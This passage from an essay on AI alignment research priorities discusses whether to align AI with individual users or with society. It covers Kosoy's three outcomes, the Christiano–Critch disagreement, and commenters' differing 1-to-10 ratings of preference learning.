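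Another problem with asking groups to work out their own standards is that producing and communicating a group's values takes work. Li points out that communities with better organizations and more free time may therefore end up with better-aligned systems. There is still a reason to consult historically disadvantaged communities, since Li describes a study of such communities in the United States in which the rules people discussed for AI systems differed from the developers' rules.

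Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, tried to identify what the disagreement depends on. She described three possible outcomes. In the worst, powerful AI serves nobody. In the middle one, developers can align AI with its user but not with society, so a small group gains absolute power. In the best, AI serves humanity as a whole. Whether researchers should concentrate on users or on society then depends on how fast each kind of work would progress without them, how hard each is, whether work on society has to wait for work on individuals, and how bad the middle outcome would be for everyone outside the small group. Kosoy found the case for putting society first unconvincing without more detailed arguments about these points.

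Christiano doubted that the technical work Critch recommended would do much about the middle outcome, since a group with that much power would have little reason to use the work. This is the problem of U again, and it applies at least as strongly to research on reflective preferences. A small group that controlled powerful AI could apply a perfect method for learning what people want on reflection to its own members alone, and get exactly what it wanted.

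A commenter, Sammy Martin, asked why people should put all their hopes on aligning individual systems when the alternative was relatively neglected. Christiano answered that he wasn't proposing that, and that he wanted to understand why Critch considered work on society so much more important "even before considering neglectedness". They risked talking past each other, because Martin was asking partly about neglectedness, while Christiano was asking about importance apart from neglectedness.

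### One out of ten or eight out of ten

Another commenter scored the same ten research areas from intuition, "on the spot", and gave preference learning 8/10 for helpfulness, where Critch had given it 1/10. Both considered it little neglected, with the commenter scoring its neglect at 2/10 for 2022 and Critch at 1/10 for 2020. They also disagreed about the helpfulness of other areas, including human-robot interaction, which the commenter rated 1/10 and Critch 6/10.

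Both sets of scores are judgments, and the commenter clearly didn't intend a measurement. But two people who know the field gave V scores of 1 and 8. That gap is much larger than the uncertainty anyone could remove by counting papers more carefully, so learning that there are 90 relevant papers rather than 535 wouldn't settle whether another is worth writing.

The gap may exist partly because the term is broad. The commenter thought Critch was mostly discussing systems with a fairly shallow grasp of what people mean, and suggested distinguishing these from systems with a deeper one. The same person could reasonably rate click prediction 1/10 and a system that can tell Ana from Ben 8/10.
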